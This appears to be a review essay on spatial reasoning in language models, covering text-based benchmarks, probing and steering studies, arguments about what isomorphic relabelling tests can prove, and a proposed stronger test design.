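When asked which direction is to the left of a person lying on their back with their head to the north, models often answered west, which is on the left of a map with north at the top. The correct answer is east, because someone who stands facing south has east to their left and ends up in this position by lying back.

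Jiang and colleagues' scores don't fully support their conclusion that changing perspective is the main bottleneck. DeepSeek correctly answered 86% of the questions about a changed viewpoint and 75% of those about fixed positions, and several smaller models did about equally well on both. All the changed-viewpoint questions came with map-based or mixed descriptions. For DeepSeek, at least, working out a layout from body-based directions seems harder than changing viewpoint once a fixed layout is available.

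#### Scenes turned into text

*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) presented SiT-Bench, which has 3,892 questions in 17 categories. Its scenes include streets, homes, games and robots at work. The researchers used image-capable models to turn pictures into detailed descriptions with distances and angles, and experts then checked the questions.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59% overall, compared with 74% for people and 27% for random guessing. The gap varied greatly by category:

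| Category | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the viewer or objects | 93% | 83% |
| View from another position | 73% | 71% |
| Outdoor navigation | 47% | 65% |
| Mental rotation | 45% | 68% |
| Counting objects across several views | 39% | 73% |

Gemini therefore matched people at taking another viewpoint but was far behind them at combining several views without counting the same object twice.

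Reasoning before answering helped most models, especially on changes of viewpoint. Qwen3-VL-32B's score in that category rose from 31% to 60%, while its overall score rose from 46% to 51%. Guo and colleagues found that image-capable models did better than their text-only counterparts on these written scenes, whereas Sidhu and Hockenmaier found no consistent advantage. SiT-Bench's descriptions come from pictures, which may make them closer to what image-capable models saw in training.

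#### A test that people also failed

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, May 2026) introduces MentalMap, a test based on descriptions of 100 simulated houses in eight languages. It has six levels, from simple facts about objects to writing out a whole scene as a graph. All 13 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had trouble with the level that requires a change of viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89% of the simple factual questions correctly but only 26% of the viewpoint questions.

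The scores behind that average varied widely with the prompt. DeepSeek scored 10% on viewpoint questions when it answered directly and 43% when told to think step by step. The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16 points. The study did not test models in a dedicated long-reasoning mode, so its results give little evidence of how well such models would do.

Some of the detailed scores suggest a problem with how the answers were formatted. On English questions about rotating the viewer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash scored exactly zero with the direct prompt, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 37%. Despite its zero, Qwen3.5-Flash reproduced whole scenes as graphs almost perfectly.

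Pan and colleagues also had at least three native speakers of each language answer a sample of the questions without taking notes. The speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages and averaged 41% on questions about how a scene changes after someone moves things. The researchers conclude that holding a described scene in memory is the bottleneck for both people and models.

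The human result doesn't establish that. The viewpoint level includes a yes-or-no question, which people should sometimes get right by guessing. A score of zero in every language is more likely if they skipped the questions, since skipped questions were marked wrong. The models also had the full description in front of them as they wrote, and could use a chain of thought as notes. MentalMap shows that its viewpoint questions were hard in this form, but it can't show that models lack an ability people have.

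### Difficulties in the newest results

The strongest models can now handle turns on a simple grid. Sidhu and Hockenmaier tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on much longer routes, fractional distances and turns that didn't follow the grid lines, and it solved those too.

Building a whole map from a description remains difficult. In SiT-Bench's mapping task, the model must turn a written record of a walk into a grid or a structured list of places. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the models, at 8%. People scored only 27%, so part of the difficulty must come from either the descriptions or the exact answer format required.

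Combining skills also still causes errors. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to follow a route given in directions relative to the body, pick out two shapes from a single list of blocks, and describe where one shape was relative to the other from the end of the route. It scored 62 out of 100, sometimes confusing similar shapes or reversing front and back.

When tested on each task separately, Gemini scored 100 for following routes, 93 for locating one object from another and 87 for naming shapes. Multiplying these scores as percentages, with the shape score counted twice because there are two shapes, gives about 70. This estimate is rough because some of the scores include partial credit, but it suggests that most of the shortfall could come from errors Gemini already made on the separate tasks rather than from a new difficulty in combining them.

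## Spatial information inside the model

Even a perfect score, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on body-based routes, can't show whether a model kept an internal map. A wrong answer doesn't rule one out either, because a model may contain the right information but fail to use it.

Lepori and colleagues found a case of this in the four open models they tested on random walks. When the models continued the walk directly, they reliably named a valid neighbour. They did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in a reply, although the two prompts differed by only a few extra tokens. The models' internal activity reflected the layout about equally well in both conditions.

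### How a linear probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list in a series of stages called layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and each position in the list is a unit. A probe is a small separate program that estimates a property, such as the column a traveller is in, from the activity. Building one takes three steps:

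1. Give the model many prompts in which the traveller's column is known, and record the activity at a chosen layer and token.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the column from the activity. A linear probe multiplies each unit's activity h by a weight w and adds the results to a constant b, so the estimate is b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ. The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible.
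3. Keep the weights fixed and test the formula on new prompts.

The last step matters because a formula with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred prompts perfectly even if the activity is random.

Researchers often score a probe with R², which compares its errors with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (probe's squared error / squared error from guessing the average)

If a grid's columns, numbered 0 to 4, are equally common, always guessing 2 gives an average squared error of 2. A probe with an average squared error of 0.5 therefore has an R² of 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than always guessing the average scores below 0.

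A high R² doesn't always mean that the model represents space. If the prompt gives the column as a digit, a probe can succeed by detecting the digit. Testing the same probe on another notation helps to rule this out.

### Finding information and showing that it matters

Even a clear map in a model's activity may not affect its answer. Without using a language model, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* produces a pattern similar to the word grid that Park and colleagues found in Llama's activity. It gives each word a random list of numbers, then adds to each list the average of the neighbouring words' lists. Plotted in two dimensions, the results form a clear 4 by 4 grid.

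In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. A model that mixes some of the previous word's activity into the current word's could therefore produce a grid as a by-product. This mixing doesn't fully explain the grid, though, because it happens from the start, while the grid appears only after many words. In the same work, switching off 32 components that copy earlier continuations cut Llama's accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible, so the grid alone was not enough for accurate predictions.

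To test whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change the activity and check whether the answer changes as expected. There are three common ways to do this:

- Ablation switches off selected units or components.
- Patching replaces activity with activity from a different prompt.
- Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activity h, with strength α, so that the new activity is h + αv.

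Any large change to a model's activity can alter its answer, so a good experiment also tests random changes of the same size. Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran such an experiment on Llama after it had read a walk on a ring. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activity moved the model's preferences 45% of the way towards the grid's neighbours, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

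### Position in six notations

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested Llama models on guiding an agent to a goal on an empty 5 by 5 grid, one move at a time. The prompt gave the agent's and goal's positions as coordinates, a drawn grid or prose, with two versions of each format. Coordinates worked best. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with coordinates in JSON, but in no more than 30% with any drawn or prose version.

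Martorell then used linear probes on the 8B model. They could recover the positions of the agent and the goal from every notation, but a probe fitted on one notation usually failed on the others. Most of what the probes detected therefore depended on how the prompt described the grid.

Some individual units were more general. Martorell looked for units equivalent to place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that respond when the animal is in a particular spot. No unit tracked the same square in all six notations, but hundreds tracked broader properties.

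| Property tracked in all six notations | Units | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's horizontal position | 448 | Middle and later layers |
| Agent's vertical position | 258 | Earliest layers |
| Whether the agent is at the edge | 373 | Layers 8 to 18 |
| Whether the chosen move leads closer to the goal | 286 | Layers 12 to 22 |

These numbers are far above chance. For the last property, a shuffled comparison gave only 12 units. The 286 units were slightly more active when the model read unrelated spatial questions than when it read non-spatial ones, but the units that tracked position were not.

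With JSON coordinates, the model reached the goal in 55% of trials when Martorell silenced the 286 units and 59% when all units were active, so those units made little difference to its success rate. Silencing the units that tracked position didn't lower the rate.

Other units may have carried the same information. With JSON, almost 60% of units were correlated with whether a move was good, and silencing that many left the model unable to give coherent answers. The correlated units also need not encode spatial information. A unit that reflected the model's confidence, for example, would help predict good moves in any task.

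### Left and right as opposite directions

A model's activity for one token can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. If the model represents left and right as opposites, their arrows should point in opposite directions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama-3.2-3B with short sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence names it.

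The directions of the probes are more informative. The table shows how many degrees each pair was from exactly opposite in layer 24. A value of 90 means the directions were unrelated. The last column gives the angles after principal component analysis, which keeps only the few dimensions with the most variation.

| Pair | All dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
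| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

In the full space, only left and right were close to opposite, while in front and behind were almost unrelated. All three pairs looked opposite after the reduction to three dimensions.

Principal component analysis may exaggerate this pattern because it normally begins by subtracting the average. Subtracting the average of any two different arrows from each leaves them pointing in exactly opposite directions. The effect is much weaker with six arrows, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Running random arrows through the same procedure would show how much of the result it explains.

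Tehenan and colleagues also added the arrows for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the arrow for "diagonally above and right". Across four such diagonals, the sums differed from the diagonal arrows by about 67° in the full space and 6° after the reduction. This could mean that the model combines directions, or only that its activity reflects both words in the phrase.

For the intervention, they steered the model towards one relation and asked it to name an object's direction. In 100 trials per relation, it gave the intended answer 100 times each for above, below and left, 79 times for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind. They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain why the model did worst on "behind", which is a single word.

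The successful trials show that these directions can control the answer, but not that the model moved the object on an internal map, because steering towards "above" may only make the word "above" more likely. A stronger test would steer the cup to a place above the table and then ask where the table is relative to the cup. An answer of "below" would be hard to explain by the word "above" being more likely.

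### Relations, headings and moves

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) tested three skills separately. One task was to combine relations, such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C". Another was to work out which way someone faces after a series of turns, and the third was to find a final position after moves, rotations and other changes. The models had to choose an answer in a single token, without written reasoning.

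The table gives the English results for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The R² scores are from the best layer for each task.

| Task | Qwen accuracy | Qwen probe R² | Llama accuracy | Llama probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Track heading | 28% | −0.01 | 2% | −0.01 |
| Update position | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

Llama got almost every answer wrong, yet probes could read relations and positions from its activity about as well as from Qwen's, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Llama scored far below chance, so it may have failed to answer in the required form.

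That information was imprecise in both models. An R² of 0.40 for Qwen's position corresponds to an average error of about 1.9 units. The paper's text also gives this R² as roughly 0.25, and its table lists layer 31 as the best layer for a version of Qwen that has only 28, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

The probes found no trace of heading, however, and Qwen's accuracy on it was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. This fits Sidhu and Hockenmaier's finding that small models often follow a route as if the traveller never turned. A linear probe could still miss a heading that the model stores in a more complicated form.

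Qwen's results in Chinese and Arabic were similar for heading. On relations, it scored 47.5% in Chinese and 31% in Arabic, and on position it scored 52.5% in Chinese and 57.5% in Arabic. Spatial information appeared at similar layers in all three languages, but the features that most affected the answers differed. An and colleagues identified these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The three tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their features, which suggests that Qwen had no single system for all of them.

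#### What changed the answers

For the position task, An and colleagues patched activity from a different sequence of moves into Qwen. Its answers shifted towards the position in that sequence, most strongly when they patched layers 14 to 18. This is better evidence that Qwen uses the position information than the probe scores alone.

Patches in the last layers had little effect, and probes found less spatial information there. An and colleagues conclude that the model builds spatial information but doesn't preserve it well enough for the final answer. However, a model that must answer with one option no longer needs the coordinates once it has chosen, so some loss in these layers is unsurprising.

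Removing the most important spatial features reportedly lowered accuracy by 14.5% on position and 29% on heading, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. The heading result is hard to interpret because Qwen never scored above 28% on that task. The 29% drop must therefore be relative, to around 20%, and Qwen was already close to guessing, so it had little knowledge of heading to lose.

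### A street map learned from taxi routes

The studies discussed so far examined general language models. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a start and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. The models never saw a map, but in principle they could have reconstructed one with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

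One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic delays, and a third on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Making legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has a map, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions without tracking the board, because columns rarely fill until near the end of the game.

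A stricter test compares two different routes to the same intersection, both on the way to the same destination. The legal next moves are identical after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same moves after both.

| Training routes | Intersection identified by probe | Score for matching continuations | Valid routes with frequent detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0% |
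| Shortest with delays | 92% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 51% |

In the last column, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest 75% of the time. They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, was much more accurate, so Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model's own map was incoherent.

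#### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. From this activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and they could usually also tell which intersection each street led to.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this information by changing its encoded position to another intersection one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would reach the goal from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they used random intersections.

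The model also encoded the direction of the destination. Without this encoding, it still made legal turns but had much more difficulty reaching distant destinations, so following the streets and heading towards a goal relied on different parts of the model.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the model losing track of its location on a good map. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and the signal for the current intersection weakens when a long ride is still far from its goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When the signal is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can take over, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there.

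This may also explain why random errors gave a better map. Each random error changed one turn in an otherwise correct route, but a model that makes an illegal turn may give all its later directions from the wrong place.

Losing track of its position doesn't explain all of the model's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the signal for the correct position, success with detours rose from 63% to 72% and the score for matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69, but many failures remained.

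The models that learned from shortest routes had much poorer maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other. Vafa and colleagues reported 91% and 92%, but they used a different kind of probe and averaged over rides, so the method can matter a lot. Even so, the model that was best at finding shortest routes had one of the worst maps, while the model with the good map took roundabout routes and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

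### Small models and frontier models

The taxi models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned only routes through one city. They show that this type of network can learn a usable map from text-like sequences, but a general language model may not do the same with a map it reads once in a prompt. The models that Martorell, Tehenan and An probed are general, but they have only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

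Larger models may represent space differently. In Martorell's navigation task, Llama models with 70 and 90 billion parameters reached the goal in at least 74% of trials with every notation. Their representation of space may depend less on the notation, or they may just be better at handling each notation separately. Martorell lacked the computing power to probe these models.

Qin and colleagues changed the internal activity of models with up to about 70 billion parameters, using family trees and other relations. In one experiment, a prompt stated that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. The researchers replaced the activity at the first mention of Beth with activity for Eve, who had the same role in another family. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother.

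A model that stores names separately from roles in this way should perform well under isomorphic relabelling. The larger models did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, though each prompt named only three people.

Outside researchers can't usually examine the activity of closed models such as GPT-5 or Gemini. In reasoning models, a probe applied to the end of the prompt would also miss positions that the model works out only as it writes its reasoning. Researchers would need to follow the activity throughout that reasoning, and change both the activity and the text to find out which the model relies on.

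## What passing or failing can prove

Outside researchers usually have no evidence about the strongest models except test scores. Some people conclude from failures on these tests that language models don't understand space, while others conclude from successes that they do.

### The argument from failure

1. A system that understands space does about equally well on tasks with the same structure.
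2. Language models do much better on some versions of a task than on other versions with the same structure.
3. Language models therefore do not understand space.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise holds for many models, such as GPT-4 when the compass directions are redefined, although the gap is now small for some of the newest models. The first premise is harder to defend.

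Two tasks can share a structure and still differ in difficulty. *Reasoning or Reciting?* gives the example of a musician who has to name the seventh note of a famous tune in an unusual key. The musician may recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note. A lower score might reflect only that extra step, but Wu and colleagues add that a model's need for the extra step may itself be a sign that it learned the tune in only one key.

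Changing a task can also add a demand that has little to do with the ability being tested. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) raises this objection to letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b. If "x y l" changes to "x y k", then "l k w" should change to "l k b", because the last letter moves on by one. GPT-4 did worse than people on such puzzles, but when it wrote and ran code to look up each letter's position, it did about as well as people. Webb and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had trouble with counting, not with analogy.

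Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the counting explanation. They argue that nobody needs to know that k is the fourth letter of a shuffled alphabet to see that it follows l. In their checks, GPT-4 named the next letter of a shuffled alphabet correctly every time. This result weakens the counting explanation for puzzles that move one letter on, but less for puzzles that skip a letter, which people also found harder.

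The same dispute arises with character grids. Counting columns is a distraction if a test is meant to measure route choice, but it is part of the skill if the test is meant to measure understanding of layout. Researchers need to decide which skill they are testing before they interpret the score.

A model may also have an ability that the test gives it no chance to use. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to people who need extra time to follow an altered rule. Models should likewise be allowed extra reasoning, which can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-5.2 on pencil puzzles. But there has to be a limit, or no result could count as a failure. If extra reasoning stops helping while a gap remains, too little reasoning is no longer a good explanation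 for the gap.

People also do worse on some unfamiliar forms of a problem, so the first premise may set a standard that people would fail. Lewis and Mitchell tested this by giving the same kinds of problem to people and GPT models. When symbols replaced the alphabet in simple letter puzzles, people did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. On harder puzzles with symbols, people's accuracy also fell sharply.

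Their clearest contrast comes from a 3 by 3 grid puzzle. Eight cells hold digits that follow a pattern, and the solver fills in the ninth.

| | Blank at the bottom right | Blank in a random cell | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 beat people when the blank was in its usual place but fell far behind them when the blank was moved. The human scores make it unlikely that moving the blank simply made the problems harder. It is also unlikely that GPT-4 failed to locate the blank, because it did so correctly for all nine positions in a comprehension check. Limited effort could still explain the drop, because the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer.

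Few tests of spatial relabelling have combined comprehension checks, human scores and a chance for the model to write out its reasoning. The redefined compass test included comprehension checks and step-by-step reasoning but no human scores. Yamada and colleagues had human scores for their map shapes but did not let models write out their reasoning.

Even a test with all three would support only the narrower conclusion that the model's method depends on details that don't affect the structure. Such a model could still partly understand space. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better on the usual form of a task mostly did better on the altered form too, and they conclude that reasoning and recall can coexist.

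### The argument from success

1. A model that had only memorised answers would fail once the names or directions changed.
2. This model still passes.
3. It therefore has more than memorised answers.
4. A model that has more than memorised answers about space understands space.
5. This model therefore understands space.

The first premise holds only if the changed version is new to the model, which outsiders can rarely confirm. An altered task can still be fairly familiar. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, all the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 also placed guitar chords more accurately in a popular alternative tuning than in other altered tunings.

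A model may also undo the change. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that has memorised a logic problem about dogs and is then given the same problem with "headphones" in place of "dogs". It could swap the word back and recall the answer. QwQ did something like this when it recognised Blocksworld behind random strings. A model that does this shows some skill in recognising the original problem, but it recalls the answer rather than working it out.

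Developers can also train a model on questions from the same program that generates the test. Every test question may then be new to the model, but the wording, route lengths and map sizes are familiar. This training made Llama 3.1 8B much better at following body-based routes but worse at describing map-based ones. A high score afterwards is weak evidence of a general skill unless the model also improves on maps from a different program.

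Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth is still poorly supported. An ordinary search program has no memorised answers and finds routes on any map, yet few people would say it understands space. A language model might pass by running the same search in text or by adding up coordinates.

### Does calculation count?

One view is that a model that calculates its answer is doing arithmetic instead of spatial reasoning. A bookkeeper who gains two dollars and one euro and then loses two dollars does the same arithmetic as a traveller who goes right 2, up 1 and left 2, so the arithmetic isn't specific to space. People can also see at a glance whether two lines cross. Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues complain in *NoReGeo* that many models instead produce "a miniature proof", and point out that robots and design software may need such judgements faster than a model can write out its steps.

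The opposite view is that working out the coordinates is arguably the spatial part of the task. The apple question contains no coordinates, so a model that places the apple at (0, 0) and the banana at (0, 1) has turned a description of movement into a layout. The model does less of this conversion if the prompt or a separate program supplies the coordinates.

There is also evidence that tasks psychologists once attributed to mental pictures can be done with words. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) used puzzles in which the solver imagines letters and combines them. In a classic example, a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, with a capital J attached below, makes an umbrella. Of their 60 puzzles, 48 were new. The models read the instructions as text, while 100 people heard them as recordings and were not allowed to draw.

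On a scale from 1 to 5, people's answers averaged 2.85, GPT-5's 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro's 3.65. OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.13, which the paper also counts as better than people, although the difference is not significant at the paper's corrected threshold. GPT-5 dropped to 2.04 with minimal reasoning, so its score depended heavily on the intermediate steps. When o3 had to generate pictures as it reasoned, its score fell to 2.77.

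Some people may also solve such puzzles in words. People with aphantasia report no mental images, yet they do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks and often describe using verbal strategies. In McCarty and Morales's study, one participant with the lowest possible score on an imagery questionnaire came fifth out of the 100. A definition of spatial reasoning that excludes working in words might therefore exclude some people's reasoning too.

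Passing a test by calculation shows that a model can work out spatial facts from a description, particularly if the model sets up the calculation itself. It doesn't show that the model imagines a layout or can judge one quickly.

### What survives every relabelling

Suppose four streets join four junctions in a loop, and four friends each keep in touch with two of the others. The junctions can be paired with the friends in a way that preserves every link, so the street plan and the social network are the same graph.

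Some questions about the streets, such as how many steps apart two junctions are or whether closing a street cuts one off, have the same answers under any relabelling, including the one that turns junctions into friends. A model could therefore answer them all correctly without representing anything particular to streets. The central limit of isomorphism tests is that whatever survives every relabelling is abstract structure, which things unrelated to space can share.

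Adding street lengths doesn't remove the problem. If every street is 100 metres long, the loop could be a square or a diamond with corners of 60 and 120 degrees. The walk between opposite corners is 200 metres in both. In a straight line, opposite corners of the square are about 141 metres apart, while those of the diamond are either 100 or about 173 metres apart, depending on the pair. Questions about links or walking distances can't be used to tell the two shapes apart, because the answers are the same for both.

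A graph also has no points between one place and the next, whereas a real traveller passes through every point between two junctions and can't leave a fenced yard without crossing the fence. Distance, angle, shape and continuity all need separate tests.

#### NoReGeo

*NoReGeo*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, is one such test. It has 2,500 short geometry questions of 25 kinds. In the text version, the model reads a few points with whole-number coordinates between −20 and 20. It might have to decide whether three points lie on one line, which of two triangles is larger, or whether an angle is a right angle. Stretching the figure can change these answers without breaking any links. A very small shift in the points can also reverse the answers to some questions, so those questions come closer to continuity than a grid map can.

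Abdullaeva and colleagues wanted to measure geometric intuition, so they required the models to answer immediately in a fixed format. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model scored about 65% and people about 74.5%. These scores are only loosely comparable because the people saw the points plotted on a grid, while models in the text version had only the numbers.

Scores also varied widely by question. In the text version, Llama 3.1 70B was right 97% of the time about whether a shape was symmetric, but 54% of the time about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles, where guessing would get about half.

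Some of the questions don't suit a test of intuition. One is to find where the line through (2, 1) and (3, 0) meets the line through (−8, −1) and (9, 0). Getting the answer, (10/3, −1/3), takes a pair of equations or a careful drawing. People scored 0% on the group of questions about intersections and segment lengths.

Formatting problems probably lowered the models' scores, because an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong even if the mathematics was right. Six of the seven models with text-only results in the main table scored exactly 0% on reflecting and rotating points, although reflecting a point across the horizontal axis only changes the sign of one number. The seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 92%, but its entire row is identical to that of an image-capable model in the same table, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

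Abdullaeva and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning alone doesn't give models this kind of understanding, but the training results they report are for image encoders, not language models. A ban on written steps doesn't prevent calculation, because a model can do some arithmetic internally before it produces its first word. NoReGeo therefore measures how well models judge geometry quickly, not whether they can work out the answers step by step.

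### Grounding in the world

Geometry alone doesn't make a representation spatial either. Patel and Pavlick found the same pattern for colours as for directions, because shades also lie at measurable distances from one another. Grounding is the question of what makes the word "north" refer to north rather than to a position in some other system.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes five kinds of grounding, two of which matter most here. A word has relational grounding if its representation is linked to those of other words, as "north" is to "south". It has referential grounding if its representation is connected to what the word refers to in the world. Tests with rotated directions measure relational grounding.

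Coelho Mollo and Millière consider reference the central problem and set two conditions for it. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, even if only through a long chain of causes. Training must also have preserved that state because the information helped the system succeed.

"North" could meet both conditions in a model trained only on text. People who travel and draw maps wrote much of what the model learned from, so the text carries information about real places. Fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers might preserve an internal state that tracks which of two cities is farther north. On this account, a model can refer to things without images or a body, and having either does not guarantee reference. For example, a model trained on photographs might represent only patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière also stress that a system can have states with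 content and still not understand anything.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Maze scores can't show which position is right, because an invented maze has no counterpart in the world for the model's states to refer to.

*Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (Luo, Gao and Deng, 2025) argues that flexible spatial reasoning depends on detailed perceptual representations, so a model with only an abstract outline of spatial relations will fall short. This is a claim about competence, which tests can address more directly.

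People with aphantasia have no mental images but can still do well on mental rotation, which seems to count against Luo and colleagues' view. Luo and colleagues reply that these people probably have the detailed representations and lack only conscious access to them. They cite brain research in which areas associated with location also carried information about what an object is. They also cite 12 cases of aphantasia caused by brain damage, in which the frontal areas that they think monitor perceptual content appeared intact.

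This argument is based on how people reason, and Luo and colleagues grant that other systems might reach the same abilities in another way. The imagery puzzles are some evidence against it, since the best models beat people using only text input and output. But those models may have trained on images. Qwen 3, a text model, averaged only 1.58 on the puzzles and its image-capable relative 1.99, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained only on text that matched the top scores would be much stronger evidence against the argument.

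### A stronger test

Careful design could answer many of these objections. The following example starts with two hexagons side by side. Flattening their zigzag rows turns them into two bricks:

```
A--B--C--D--E
|     |     |
F--G--H--I--J
```

The hexagon and brick versions have the same ten places and eleven links, and only the direction words differ. "Up-right" and "down-right" on the hexagons become "right" on the bricks, and "up-left" and "down-left" become "left". One route from B to A is "down-right, down, down-left, up-left, up" on the hexagons and "right, down, left, left, up" on the bricks. Since the links are identical, connectivity can't explain a difference in scores between the two versions.

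Other shapes allow the same comparison. A triangular map can be redrawn as a square grid with one diagonal across each cell, and a ring of twelve locations as the border of a 4 by 4 grid. Researchers can then compare each shape with a version that has the same links, so they don't have to compare a honeycomb with a square grid whose links differ.

After the models' release, researchers use a private program to create 400 larger maps with random object names. The model reads a whole map and a route, then names the object at the end of the route. The researchers remove patterns that would let a shortcut, such as naming the starting object, beat random guessing. They then use a second program, with different wording and map sizes, to test whether a high score carries over.

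Each map appears in three notations: a list of links with directions, a character grid, and a written walk that covers every link. A separate question about what lies one step from a named place measures how well the model reads each notation.

The bricks and the border of the 4 by 4 grid need only four direction words, so they suit a relabelling test. Nine of the 24 ways to assign those words give every word a new direction. Five of the nine keep opposite directions opposite, and the other four don't. Both groups change all four words, so comparing them holds the number of changed words constant. The prompt defines all four words, and in a comprehension check the model must take one step under the new rule, which it can't do by copying the definitions.

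The models answer each question twice, once immediately and once with ample room to reason. The researchers count missing or badly formatted answers separately. People answer the same questions without a time limit, half of them with pen and paper. Each person sees only one version of a map.

The geometry test uses pairs of maps with the same links and street lengths but different angles, like the square and the diamond. The model has to determine which pair of opposite corners in each map is closer in a straight line, or whether the distances are equal.

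With 400 questions in each condition, a difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. With 50 questions, it would be about 20 points.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Hexagons score lower than bricks, though the model reads both equally well | The model has trouble tracking position with the hexagon's direction words |
| Both kinds of changed directions score equally well | The model looks up each word and calculates |
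| Scores hold up when opposites stay opposite and drop when they don't | The model relies on how directions relate to one another |
| Both kinds score badly, and the wrong answers fit the usual directions | The model falls back on familiar meanings |
| People show the same drop as the model | The changed version is harder in itself |
| Routes are right but straight-line distances are wrong | The model handles connectivity better than geometry |

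These comparisons only work if the model makes some mistakes, because a model that gets everything right on short routes would show no differences between versions. The researchers should therefore lengthen the routes until the model answers about 80% of the ordinary questions correctly, then use those lengths for every other version.
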